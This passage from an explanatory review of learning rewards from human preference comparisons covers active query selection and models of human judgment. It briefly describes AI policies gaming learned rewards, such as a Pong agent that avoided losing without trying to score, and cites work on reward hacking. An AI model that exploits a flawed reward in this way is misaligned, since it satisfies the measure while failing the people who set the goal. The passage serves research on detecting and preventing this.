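In practice these steps ran in parallel, so policy training didn't have to wait for the person. Questions also became rarer over time, and in the robot tasks their rate had halved after two million training steps.

For eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers collected 700 human answers per task and compared the results with those from a simulated teacher, which always preferred the clip with more true reward, and from ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. With 1,400 simulated answers it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to movements that usually come before success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot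 called Ant, where they were clearly better. There, the instructions had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped.

The seven Atari games were harder and took 5,500 human answers each. With only 3,300 simulated answers, the policy came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but policies trained on simulated answers never came close on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. Policies trained on human answers often did about as well as policies trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only overtaking.

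The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Besides the backflip, they used 800 answers to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic. The contractors' work on the standard tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences from the results with simulated answers may be due to chance.

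### What happens when a part is missing

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using simulated answers. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not reliably help, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Collecting all the answers at the start did much more harm. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A reward model fitted only to early clips captures part of the true reward, and the policy reaches situations missing from those clips as it improves. The researchers concluded that people need to keep answering questions while the policy trains.

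Later work has found similar failures. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners that sample many possible movements and favour those that score well on a reward learned from preferences. In a simulated plate-sliding task, favouring high-scoring movements lowered the true reward from the start, even when the learned reward was fitted to 2,000 answers. In a drawer task, however, the initial loss became a gain at around 1,200 answers.

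Clips were also much more useful than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true.

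They also tested fitting the reward to scores instead of comparisons. When the simulated teacher gave the true total reward for each clip rather than a choice, the robots learned much less well, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, neither kind of answer was consistently better. They had also found that people could give consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores. But a score doesn't have to be an exact number. Kharyal and colleagues ask people to sort single runs into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and cite an earlier study in which people found this took less effort than comparing pairs.

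### What people judge in a clip

The formula above assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each clip, called the *partial return*. The instructions to contractors in the 2017 study matched this assumption: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." But a person may object to a clip of a car speeding towards a wall even if the clip ends before the crash.

Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) the total if the agent first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps, and

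P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

If chance plays no part in what happens, the sum simplifies to

regret(A) = V\*(start of A) − (partial return of A + V\*(end of A)).

In the grid where every step has a reward of −1, two clips of two steps can both start five steps from the goal, with the agent walking towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

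In other cases the two models favour different clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty, for the scrape. The second has the lower regret if scraping the wall was the best option left. When chance is involved, partial return also favours buying a lottery ticket and winning over not buying one, while regret favours not buying.

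There are other possibilities between these two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which people judge clips by the *bootstrapped return*, the reward within the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. This agrees with regret when two clips start in the same state, but may not otherwise. Suppose that in one clip the agent starts 20 steps from the goal and walks two steps towards it. The bootstrapped return is −2 − 18 = −20, and the regret is zero. In another clip, the agent starts five steps from the goal and walks two steps away from it, so the bootstrapped return is −2 − 7 = −9. Someone judging by bootstrapped return would prefer the second clip, while someone judging by regret would prefer the first because the agent is heading in the right direction.

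### Evidence from human answers

Knox and colleagues tested their idea on people recruited online. Participants drove a delivery van across a 10×10 grid, with a gain of 50 for reaching the destination, a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep, and small losses and gains for road surfaces, roadblocks and coins. They learned these values as amounts of money, practised driving, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

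The regret model predicted these answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving the actual answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model therefore describes the answers better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

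With few answers, rewards fitted under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial-return model. With many answers, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers only to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

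They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to find a reward whose best policies are correct, while answers based on partial return may not be. One of their examples is a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers don't reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. Occasional mistakes would help in theory, because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. But when comparing winning with safety, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts one mistake in about 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and one in about 8,000 if it is 9, and no user will answer enough questions to tell these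 rates apart.

The main weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people know what the best behaviour would be. Participants in the van task knew the rewards and could easily recognise bad driving, but someone judging an unfamiliar robot may not know what else it could have done. The model is also harder to compute, because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward that the program is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated them by preparing a set of policies in advance, recording how much of each feature every policy accumulates, and taking the best of these policies for each candidate reward.

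A small example from robotics suggests that people don't simply add up rewards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true total reward shown above it. On some pairs, most still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against the partial-return model, but it doesn't establish the regret model, since people may dislike clumsy movement whether or not it delays the task.

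*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but a program fits partial return. The program learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this shortfall as a negative reward. If it learned the shortfalls exactly, the mistake would be harmless, because the highest possible total would be zero and only taking the best action at every step would achieve it. But comparisons don't determine the constant added to every value. If the learned values are slightly too high, the best actions earn a little on every step, and an agent that can choose when to finish has a reason to keep going.

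### Changing the comparison or the question

One solution is to compare only clips for which partial return and regret give the same prediction. They do so when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason. But a person's answer about a long trajectory doesn't show which part of it they liked.

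Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the van task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret, people's answers agreed more with whichever quantity they saw. This is useful only as a demonstration, because a designer who could compute those quantities would already know the reward. Teaching people to work out one of the two also changed their answers. But people taught to use regret didn't apply it in a new game, probably because the calculation was tiring. Even so, untrained people's answers in that game fit the regret model better than the answers of people trained in partial return fit the partial return model.

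The easiest change is to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift in answers towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced a smaller shift towards regret, which could have been chance. Each group had only nine people. When the program fitted the matching model, answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal driving more often than answers to the neutral one. A designer who intends to fit partial return therefore has some reason to ask about outcomes, much as in the 2017 instructions.

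This dispute has mattered less for language models, because most of their training compares complete replies to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that each reply is then treated as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between the preference models. They expect the choice of preference model to matter more when a language model works through many steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by where it seems to be heading and by what the language model could have written instead. It reports that training language models with a regret-based method gave consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on datasets of human preferences.

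### Learning without a reward model

If people judge clips by regret, a program can skip the reward model and fit a policy directly to their answers. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does this in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. In that version, the log-probability that the best policy gives an action is proportional to the action's *advantage*, which is its negative regret. The program can therefore use the log-probabilities of the policy it is fitting in place of rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula.

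Suppose the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 and 0.1, so in the simplest version of the formula the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 67%. If the person chooses A, training makes the actions in A more likely relative to those in B. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it doesn't require trying out actions or estimating V\*. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same method, partly to avoid the computational difficulties of reinforcement learning. But the method doesn't produce a separate reward that the designer could inspect or reuse in another room.

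Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, found that this approach wrongly treats every clip as if the best policy had produced it. Suppose a clumsy policy does better by going left and a skilled one by going right. A program without a record of which policy made each clip will get contradictory results and treat them as chance. Cho and colleagues record the policy behind each clip and measure regret using what that policy would go on to achieve. They report significant improvements on simulated robot tasks. The policy is easy to record when the clips come from the system's own training, but a collection of old recordings may not include it.

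*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) also trains a policy on segment preferences without a reward model, but with a different assumption about people. The researchers suppose that a person judges a clip by the reward within it plus a rough guess at how the policy shown would continue. The person only needs to extrapolate from what they have just watched, not to know the best possible behaviour.

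The method runs the current policy, cuts its trajectories into clips and pairs the clips at random. Several evaluators choose the better clip in each pair, and the method inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the difference in reward from their votes. If 37 of 50 evaluators choose A, for example, the estimated difference is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The policy update makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to this difference and with a limit on how far the policy can change.

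The best clip length depends on two sources of error. Judgments of very short clips depend almost entirely on the evaluator's guess about what would happen next. With long clips, evaluators can judge fewer of them in the same viewing time, so chance affects the result more. Assmus and colleagues derived an error bound with one term for each effect and confirmed the pattern on a simulated running robot. As they allowed more viewing time, the best clip length increased.

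On three simulated robots, with the longest version of the task and a well-chosen clip length, their method beat three others that also work without a reward model. They also trained GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text by comparing single sentences. With continuations of up to 64 tokens (word fragments), the method did about as well as the best alternative. As the continuations grew to 256 tokens, it reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the methods that compared whole continuations slowed down.

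All these answers came from programs. In the robot experiments, the simulated teacher also judged clips exactly as the method assumes people do, using the reward the policy went on to collect. The number of answers needed is another obstacle. On a task of 1,000 steps with 50-step clips, training took 100 policy updates, each using about 900 pairs with 50 answers per pair, or about 4.5 million answers in total. Christiano and colleagues used 700 on similar robots. Assmus and colleagues suggest that a learned model of people's preferences could supply most of the answers, but acknowledge that it might have the same problems as the reward model they set out to avoid.

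## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and many answers carry much less. A program learns almost nothing from asking the user to compare two nearly identical runs, or a good run with one that spills the coffee. *Active learning* means choosing each question according to what the program still doesn't know. This requires a measure of uncertainty, which a single best-fitting reward doesn't provide.

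### Keeping a belief about the weights

Instead of one estimate, the program keeps a *belief*, meaning a probability for every possible set of weights θ. When the user gives answer q to query Q, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

P(θ | q, Q) ∝ P(q | Q, θ) × P(θ).

P(θ) is the belief before the answer, and P(q | Q, θ) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a user with weights θ would give answer q.

If the user picks the detour over the direct run, for example, the program's belief changes the same way it did for the written reward in the earlier two-intent example. The user makes this choice with probability 0.73 if they mind everything equally and 0.12 if they mind closeness to the person twice as much, so the program's belief in equal penalties rises from 50% to 86%.

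Real weights vary continuously, so the program can't list every possibility. Instead, it draws a sample of weight sets, in which more likely sets appear more often, and does its calculations on the sample.

### Scoring a question

A good question is one whose answer should change the belief a lot. The usual score is the *mutual information* between the answer and the weights:

I = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ).

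H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When there are two possible answers and one has probability p, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50/50, 0.47 bits at 90/10 and zero if the answer is certain. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the user's intent, because a user who finds two runs about equally good could pick either.

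Here are three questions for a case where the user mainly wants the arm to avoid either the laptop or the person, and the two intents are equally likely.

| Pair of runs | Chance of choosing A under each intent | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the intent were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are nearly identical | 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A passes close to the person, B close to the laptop | 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
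| A keeps the cup level, B spills | 90% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

A rule that scores pairs only by uncertainty about the answer gives the first two pairs the same score, although the answer to the first gives no information about the reward. Comparing the direct run with the detour, where the choice probabilities are 0.73 and 0.12, gives 0.30 bits, which is between the values for the first two pairs.

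With M sampled weight sets, the program calculates the same score as

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_θ P(q | Q, θ) log₂ [P(q | Q, θ) / P̄(q)],

where P̄(q) is the average probability of answer q over the sample. It does this for every candidate pair and asks about the one with the highest score. Scoring a large pool is slow, so *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same measure but solves directly for the most informative pair.

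### Why volume removal favours identical runs

Before 2019, *volume removal* was a popular rule for choosing a robot's questions. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the rule picks the question with the largest expected loss in this total. If the program expects answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, A removes 1 − p and B removes p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is one half.

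*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that two identical runs get the highest possible score under this measure. Every possible user picks each run with probability one half, so the expected loss is 0.5, the maximum for any question. The loss appears only because the program hasn't yet rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and rescaling them restores the original belief. Under mutual information, identical runs get the lowest possible score.

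Volume removal had worked reasonably well anyway. The researchers think this is because search algorithms usually settle on some other pair before they find an identical one. But volume removal still tends to produce questions that people can't answer. For example, if a robot's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 divides the possibilities in half, but the user won't see the difference.

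### Faster learning and easier questions

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and used each rule to choose from 500,000 candidate pairs. On all four tasks, the learned weights approached the true ones faster with mutual information. The simulated users also picked the worse run less often with it, especially in the first few questions, but they gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than with random questions.

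Adding an "about equal" button reduced wrong answers under both rules. It also sped up learning with volume removal, because comparing identical runs was no longer an optimal query, but learning was still faster with mutual information.

The simulated users answered according to the same formula that the program used to predict them, but real people may not. Fifteen participants did the driving and tossing tasks in simulation, and twelve worked with a physical robot arm. Each answered 30 questions per task in random order, 15 chosen by mutual information and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour learned from mutual information. These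 studies show that volume removal is a poor rule for people, but they didn't include random questions, so they don't show how much careful selection adds over random choice.

Work the researchers later cited suggests that easy questions may also mislead people into thinking the robot hasn't understood something it has already learned.

### Starting from demonstrations and knowing when to stop

A program that starts with no information about the user's preferences has to use its first questions to learn the basics. In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) formed the initial belief from demonstrations and refined it with comparisons. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are difficult to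 give, starting with three demonstrations worked less well than starting with one, because the poor ones concentrated the initial belief on the wrong weights.

In a study with 15 participants, the program took about 45 seconds to produce each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Participants still preferred giving one demonstration and answering 15 comparisons to giving five demonstrations, but they didn't rate the combination as easier to use. These experiments on starting from demonstrations used volume removal to choose the questions, so choosing them by mutual information might have worked better.

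In both studies, the program stops asking when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to justify the user's time. The designer sets that minimum, in bits, for each question. In the two-intent example, the choice between the direct run and the detour is expected to provide 0.30 bits at first, but only 0.14 bits if repeated after the user has picked the detour once. If the minimum is 0.2 bits and no better question is available, the program should ask once and stop.

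The researchers present this rule as optimal, but their proof covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. An early answer can make a later question more valuable than it first seemed, so a program that adapts its questions could stop too soon. The method as a whole has a related problem. The 2019 study claimed that choosing the best next question each time would come close to the best possible sequence, but the 2020 follow-up says that mutual information has no such guarantee.

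### Whether selection beats chance

Random questions are harder to beat than volume removal. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three reward models and asked about the pairs the models disagreed on most, but this did not reliably beat choosing pairs at random. Disagreement can mislead in much the same way as volume removal if the program counts only which run each model expects to win. When half the models give run A a 51% chance of winning and half give it 49%, they are as divided as possible about the winner, but the user's answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information. The CLARIFY method avoids near-ties differently, by choosing pairs that are far apart under a learned distance measure.

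Large neural networks are harder still, because they have too many parameters for the program to sample a belief over all of them. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways to handle this, including an ensemble of five networks. Their own method keeps a belief over only 200 combinations of a network's parameters and updates it using only the newest answer. They gave each method 60 simulated answers on each of 12 control tasks. All five methods did at least as well as with random questions when the program chose questions by mutual information, but at least one did worse when it chose them by disagreement, and likewise by uncertainty about the answer.

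Zhou and Biyik's method did at least as well as the other four, which is a modest result, and some of its advantage didn't come from choosing questions. It matched or beat the others on average even when its questions were random, which suggests that representing uncertainty well also matters. On most individual tasks, however, it did best when it chose its questions. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. The policies eventually trained on the rewards from the different active methods performed about equally well. When the answers came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted them well, probably because different people wanted different things.

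### Selecting questions for language models

With a language model, the program has to choose which two replies to show for a given prompt. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) calculate uncertainty only for the reward model's final layer, which has about 512 parameters, and use a single best estimate for the rest of the network. They approximate the belief about the final layer's parameters with a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is wider in directions where a small change has less effect on how well the model fits the users' comparisons.

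The program then draws one reward from this belief and picks the reply that scores highest under it, a technique called *Thompson sampling*. It chooses the second reply partly for its strength, which helps to find the best reply, and partly for how uncertain its chance of losing to the first is. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much strength counts. Unlike mutual information, this rule is also meant to find good replies during learning.

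The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of the human judge. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward predicted 59.7% of unseen judgements with the best setting of α, against 56.1% with random pairs. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

These gains are less certain than they look. The first comparison averages three runs, and the random baseline varied by about two percentage points between runs. The second comes from a single run, in which the baseline did worse than it had with less than half the data. Both report the best result from five values of α, which was 0.5 in the first comparison and 1 in the second. Every value beat the baseline, so choosing comparisons probably helped somewhat. However, the researchers measured only the accuracy of the reward model, not the replies of a language model trained on it.

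Results on other language models are mixed. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), a form of Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive collection, though rules using uncertainty estimates could differ greatly from one another. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies a similar approach to a reward model of about nine billion parameters by adding small components that estimate uncertainty. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a new selection rule led to better choices among eight candidate replies than existing rules did, but its advantage over one classical statistical design was fairly small.

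*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that first selects prompts where the language model is uncertain, then filters the pairs of replies by their difference in reward. Random selection with the same budget was a strong competitor. One likely reason is that a capable model's own replies are already varied and relevant, so a random pair is often a reasonable one to ask about.

Mutual information also counts all information about the weights equally, even if it wouldn't change which behaviour is best. This limitation may matter here. If the same run is best whether a degree of tilt is worth two centimetres of clearance or three, the user gains nothing from helping the program find out which value is right. Thompson sampling partly avoids this by concentrating on options that might be the best.

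### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Choosing comparisons should help most when the program can predict where its belief is unreliable. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al., October 2026) applies this idea, starting from the problem described earlier, in which a person demonstrating the coffee task neglects one feature and the program infers from the inconsistency that the person doesn't care about it.

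This mistake also leads the program to choose worse questions. Suppose the demonstrations have left it 95% sure that the user doesn't care about distance to the person, when in fact they do. Suppose also that the user would choose a given option in a comparison 90% of the time if they cared about distance and 10% of the time if they didn't. Asking for that comparison would provide an expected 0.53 bits of information if the program thought both possibilities equally likely, but only 0.12 bits at 95% confidence. The program therefore gives low priority to the most useful question, and if it does ask, it needs several answers to overturn its initial belief.

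The method first sorts the features into three groups. It measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations. A feature the teacher was paying attention to should vary little, but what counts as little differs between features. Merker and colleagues solved this in their earlier study by simulating policies that did and did not optimise each feature, then checking which kind the observed variation resembled more closely. A language model also judges whether each feature matters for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as those involving a nearby apple.

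The program then edits its belief one group at a time:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and makes the belief flat, so that only the user's answers will determine those weights.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the belief near zero, more tightly the more often the language model called the feature irrelevant.

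After this, the ordinary mutual-information score is higher for pairs that differ on the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about those features. The robot can also name the feature that is still uncertain and ask the user to focus on it, in which case the program treats the answer as evidence about that feature alone.

### What the informed belief gained

In simulation, Merker and colleagues used the coffee task and a second task in which the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each task had four relevant features and four distracting objects. A simulated teacher gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the features, which made 20 configurations in all. The researchers measured the true reward of the 20 runs that the learned reward ranked highest.

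The edited belief beat standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain across all configurations and numbers of questions was 30.8%, after four questions on the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The 13% average is a better guide to what a designer can expect. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

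Naming the feature had mixed effects in simulation. With one neglected feature, performance rose quickly and then declined. The program learned about that feature from the answers but not how to balance it against the others, and the feature's weight grew relative to theirs.

Twelve people then tried all four combinations of standard or edited belief, with or without the explanation. With each combination, they answered 10 questions on each of two tasks, one where the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and one where they had neglected the person. The edited belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer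 any of the four versions, and one participant liked weighing all the features without being told where to look.

Explanations probably helped people more than they helped simulated users because a simulated user can easily consider four features at once, so telling it to ignore three only removes information. A person who has trouble keeping track of all four may give a more reliable answer about one.

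The study measured how well participants could convey goals the researchers had given them. Participants heard the four objectives before each condition and watched three runs that were good under the researchers' reward. People teaching a robot their own preferences might find the comparisons harder.

The researchers also had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After 10 questions, the edited belief produced paths that kept clear of both. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, standard active learning took the knife much closer to it than the edited belief did. But when they had neglected the direction of the blade, even random questions worked about as well as the edited belief, because the available runs varied so much in direction that almost any pair revealed something about it. Runs that avoided both the cat and the stove were less common,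 so questions about balancing the two were harder to find by chance.

### Getting the list of features right

All of this depends on having the right features and sorting them correctly. If the program wrongly classifies a feature as one the teacher neglected, it discards good evidence and starts with a worse reward than it had. In the simulations, this happened with the arm's height above the table, and the program needed several answers to recover. The user study doesn't show how often this error would occur with real teachers, because the researchers supplied the correct grouping in every condition and used the same simulated demonstrations for everyone.

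Wrongly calling a feature irrelevant is probably worse. The program then assigns high confidence to a weight near zero, so it is unlikely to ask about the feature and may never correct the mistake. This is more likely for users with unusual concerns, because the language model is instructed to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to treat doubtful features as irrelevant. If a user wants the cup kept away from a particular bowl, perhaps because it holds something fragile, the program could discount that preference before asking its first question. It can't ask at all about a feature missing from the list, such as the arm's speed.

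## Ambiguous answers: what they cost and how to handle them

When a program asks many times whether the direct run or the detour is better and gets a nearly even split of answers, several quite different situations could be the cause.

The two clips may look alike. If one run passes 30 centimetres from the laptop and the other passes 31, a viewer who cares about the distance still can't see which is better.

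Each clip may be better in a different respect. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by a robot to put toast on a plate. In one, the robot uses a spatula but drops the toast. In the other, it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. A viewer can see the difference clearly and still not know which attempt is better overall.

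The person may have missed something in the clip or misunderstood the task. Someone judging the coffee runs might not see a spill hidden behind the laptop, or might think the arm is supposed to move fast.

Finally, different people may want different things. The laptop's owner may prefer the detour, while a colleague standing beside the table prefers the direct run, and each is right about their own preference.

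Asking again helps to tell these situations apart.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| The clips look alike | Answers vary | Answers vary |
| Each is better in a different respect | Answers vary, or the person declines to choose | Answers depend on what each person values |
| The person misread the clip | A second viewing may change the answer | Most disagree with the first answer |
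| The person misread the task | Same wrong answer | Those who understood the task disagree |
| People want different things | Same answer | Steady disagreement |

Most datasets contain only one answer per pair, so a program can't run this test on them. There may also be no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference about the pair, and that others reflect weak preferences that the question itself helped to form.

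### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose each answer is wrong with a fixed probability ε, whatever the question, and the program is given ε. Before the answer arrives, its entropy is at most 1 bit. Even if the program had the correct answer, it couldn't predict whether the user would make a mistake. That remaining uncertainty is H(ε), the entropy defined earlier for a two-way answer, with ε as the probability. One answer can therefore provide at most 1 − H(ε) bits about the user's intent, so replacing one error-free answer to an ideal question takes at least 1/(1 − H(ε)) answers.

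| Error rate | Most information per answer | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 bits | 34 |

As a user's answers become less reliable, the number of questions needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A user who is right 60% of the time has to answer at least 34 questions to convey as much information as a user who is always right conveys in one.

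These figures are a bound, and real programs do worse. The bound assumes both answers are equally likely before the user replies. If the program is already 90% sure of the correct answer, an error-free answer provides 0.47 bits and an answer with a 10% error rate provides 0.21, so the program needs 2.2 times as many answers instead of 1.9. Simple ways of correcting errors are also inefficient. With a 20% error rate, asking the same question three times and taking the majority still gives the wrong result 10% of the time, and getting below 1% requires asking 13 times.

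Repetition works only if the errors are independent. A user who thinks the arm is supposed to hurry will give the same wrong answer 13 times. If a program assumes a 10% error rate, each answer that points the same way multiplies its odds by nine, so three such mistakes take it from even odds to a 99.9% probability for the wrong intent. Random errors slow learning, but systematic errors like these can make a program confident in the wrong intent. The formula gives a full bit for a person who is wrong every time, because a program with this information could reverse every answer, but programs usually lack such information about systematic errors.

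Real error rates also vary from question to question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make most of their mistakes on pairs with nearly equal rewards. Choosing the worse run in such a pair does little harm, and the main loss is the wasted question. A mistake on a pair with very different rewards does much more damage, and the model assigns it almost no probability.

### Testing people on close pairs

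In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how often people's choices between two clips match the true reward. The labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the clip that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. They answered 60 questions at each of several differences in true reward between the clips, and their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank. The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so ordinary users would probably make more mistakes.

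Close pairs come up often because some selection rules favour them. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and Mu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this disagreement grows as the true rewards get closer. This is because the Bradley–Terry curve, which converts a difference in reward into a chance of winning, is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose two reward models misjudge the difference between two clips by one point in opposite directions. If the clips are truly equal, the models predict differences of 1 and −1, which give the first clip a 73% or 27% chance of winning. If the first clip is truly better by 4 points, they predict differences of 5 and 3, which give it a 99% or 95% chance. The same errors therefore produce a disagreement of 46 percentage points in the first case and only 4 in the second. The proof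 assumes that the models' errors are the same size for every pair and centred on the truth, which is unlikely early in training.

The researchers used a simulated teacher that guesses at random when the full trajectories behind the two clips differ in reward by less than 30% of the recent average. On four tasks, only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen because the reward models disagreed on them differed enough for this teacher to answer without guessing. The researchers' method first has the robot practise a range of distinct behaviours without any reward. It then looks for pairs that come from behaviours with different estimated rewards and on which the reward models disagree. This raised the share of answerable pairs to 29% to 48%, though the gains on a four-legged robot were small.

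Policies trained this way beat those from four other methods on most tasks. Part of this advantage comes from the practice phase, which improved results considerably even with the old selection rule. The test also favours the method, because the simulated teacher fails only on pairs of trajectories with similar rewards, and the method tries to avoid those pairs.

### Six simulated teachers

People also depart from the ideal in ways other than making mistakes on close pairs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built six simulated teachers in *B-Pref* to study such departures one at a time.

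| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Random | Picks with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Reverses one correct answer in ten |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |

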